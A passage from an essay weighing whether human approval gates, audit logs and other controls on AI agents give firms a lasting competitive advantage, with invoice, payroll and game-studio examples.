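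The link was weaker in firms with more efficient operations. Liu and colleagues suspect that pressure to get more work done reduces human oversight in those firms. That explanation would fit the experiments on hurried approvers, but the study did not measure oversight.

Their other evidence is an anecdote. IBM's share price rose sharply after it announced an AI partnership that featured governance rules and human involvement. Investors may have liked the partnership itself rather than these controls, and a single price movement is not enough to tell which.

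*Artificial intelligence capability and firm value*, a study of US listed firms from 2000 to 2024, found that financial performance rose with AI capability up to a point and then fell. It attributes the fall to the growing cost of safeguards and complexity. Most of the period predates AI agents, and the curve is another correlation, but it suggests that controls can cost more than they return as a firm uses AI for more kinds of work.

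Almost no research directly examines the link between governance and business results. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), which draws together nine earlier reviews, found growing agreement on practices such as audits and documentation but called for research to test them. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) proposes a way to calculate the return on AI investment and leaves the relationship between mature governance and investment results to future work. It recommends following organisations over time, which would at least show whether the controls or the good results came first.

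### Whether competitors can copy the controls

Competitors can copy most of the technology quickly. LangGraph, Temporal and OpenAI's framework all let a developer pause an agent for approval. The method for making a log tamper-evident is public, and Anthropic now switches on its automated reviewer for customers without requiring them to qualify for it. A firm that buys these controls benefits from them, but so does any competitor with the same supplier.

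In *Decision 4*, part of Bain's guide to AI strategy, Elk, Whitten and colleagues argue that the advantage comes from a company's "enterprise orchestration", the layers that hold its agents, tools and working methods and decide what each agent may do. They accept that a company can buy most of the technology and that whatever it builds may be obsolete within months, but argue that it should still own these layers.

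Besides the usual checks on tool calls, Elk and colleagues recommend a registry that lists every agent and tool, so that anything missing from it cannot run. They also recommend that agents pass automatic quality tests before they start real work. They expect such a shared platform to save effort, because without one the third team to build an agent spends months on problems that the first team has already solved.

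The know-how in these layers is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose the invoice firm has learned that one haulage company's bills exceed their purchase orders by up to 4% because of fuel surcharges, while the same difference at another supplier usually means a mistake. It has written both facts into its rules and built test cases from years of past errors. A competitor that buys the same software can also pause payments, but it does not get these rules, so it would have to learn its own suppliers' habits to decide which payments to pause.

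That knowledge meets Barney's criteria better than the software does, because it is specific to the firm and slow to reproduce. But an employee who moves to a competitor takes some of it with her. A new model could also become a substitute for it. If the model can work out the surcharge from old invoices in a minute, years of written rules lose much of their value.

Elk and colleagues argue that a company should own the orchestration layer because its competitive advantage and the control of its risks both lie there. Controlling risk can justify the cost even if the layer gives no competitive advantage. The invoice firm, for example, needs to know who authorised each of its payments, even if every competitor knows the same about its own.

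Bain's example is Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending. Nearly all of Ramp's employees used AI tools, but most had stopped getting better at using them, so Ramp built an internal system called Glass that shares one employee's successful method with the others. The account describes a productivity tool rather than approvals or audit trails, and it doesn't compare Ramp's results with those of its competitors. Bain also sells advice on AI programmes, so it has an interest in persuading companies that they need a large one.

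A firm can own the know-how without writing all its own software. The invoice firm could rent an orchestration product and still keep its rules, test cases and error records in a form it can move to another vendor. By Bain's own rule of thumb, building an agent is about 20% of the work, testing it is 60% and monitoring it is 20%. Much of that testing depends on the firm's own cases, whoever wrote the software. But Elk and colleagues are right that a vendor can limit which models and data a customer may use, and a firm that cannot export its rules has given up part of its know-how.

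How long a lead lasts depends partly on how fast competitors collect evidence. As calculated earlier, a firm needs about 7,500 reviews that find nothing wrong before it can stop reviewing a type of payment with a possible loss of $5,000. A firm that reviews 1,000 such payments a day needs eight working days. A competitor that reviews 50 a day needs 150 working days, or about seven months. The larger firm's head start comes from handling more payments, and it ends when the competitor has enough reviews of its own.

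### When each side is right

A hypothetical payroll company pays the employees of 300 client firms. Its clients cannot watch its AI agents, and a mistake could leave hundreds of people without wages. For years, the company has recorded which changes to employees' bank details were genuine and which were fraudulent, and it regularly tests its reviewers with seeded cases. If the test results are good and clients care about them, the company could win business from competitors that have no results. Its controls could give it a lasting advantage because competitors cannot buy its record of past changes along with the approval software, which they can get in a week.

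The advantage would shrink if clients began to require seeded tests from every bidder. Companies without results would drop out, and the rest would compete on price, how many errors they caught and how many genuine payments they delayed. Know-how could still set the best firms apart from the average, but simply having an approval gate would not.

The sceptics are right that these controls give no competitive advantage to a small studio whose agents write code for a video game. Developers can undo most mistakes with version control, and the programming tool's built-in reviewer handles most of the rest. Customers never ask who approved a change. If the studio makes a person approve every command, it will release the game later than a competitor that doesn't. Both studios still need firm limits on the few actions they cannot undo, such as deleting customers' accounts.

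The invoice firm is more like the studio than the payroll company, because its customers buy its products and are unlikely to care how it pays suppliers. Even excellent controls would therefore win it few sales, but they could save it $3.25 million a year if its clerks stop 60% of bad invoices. If competitors keep losing money to the same frauds, the firm can gain an advantage by using the saving to cut prices or invest. That advantage ends once competitors install controls that work as well, although the firm still keeps the saving.
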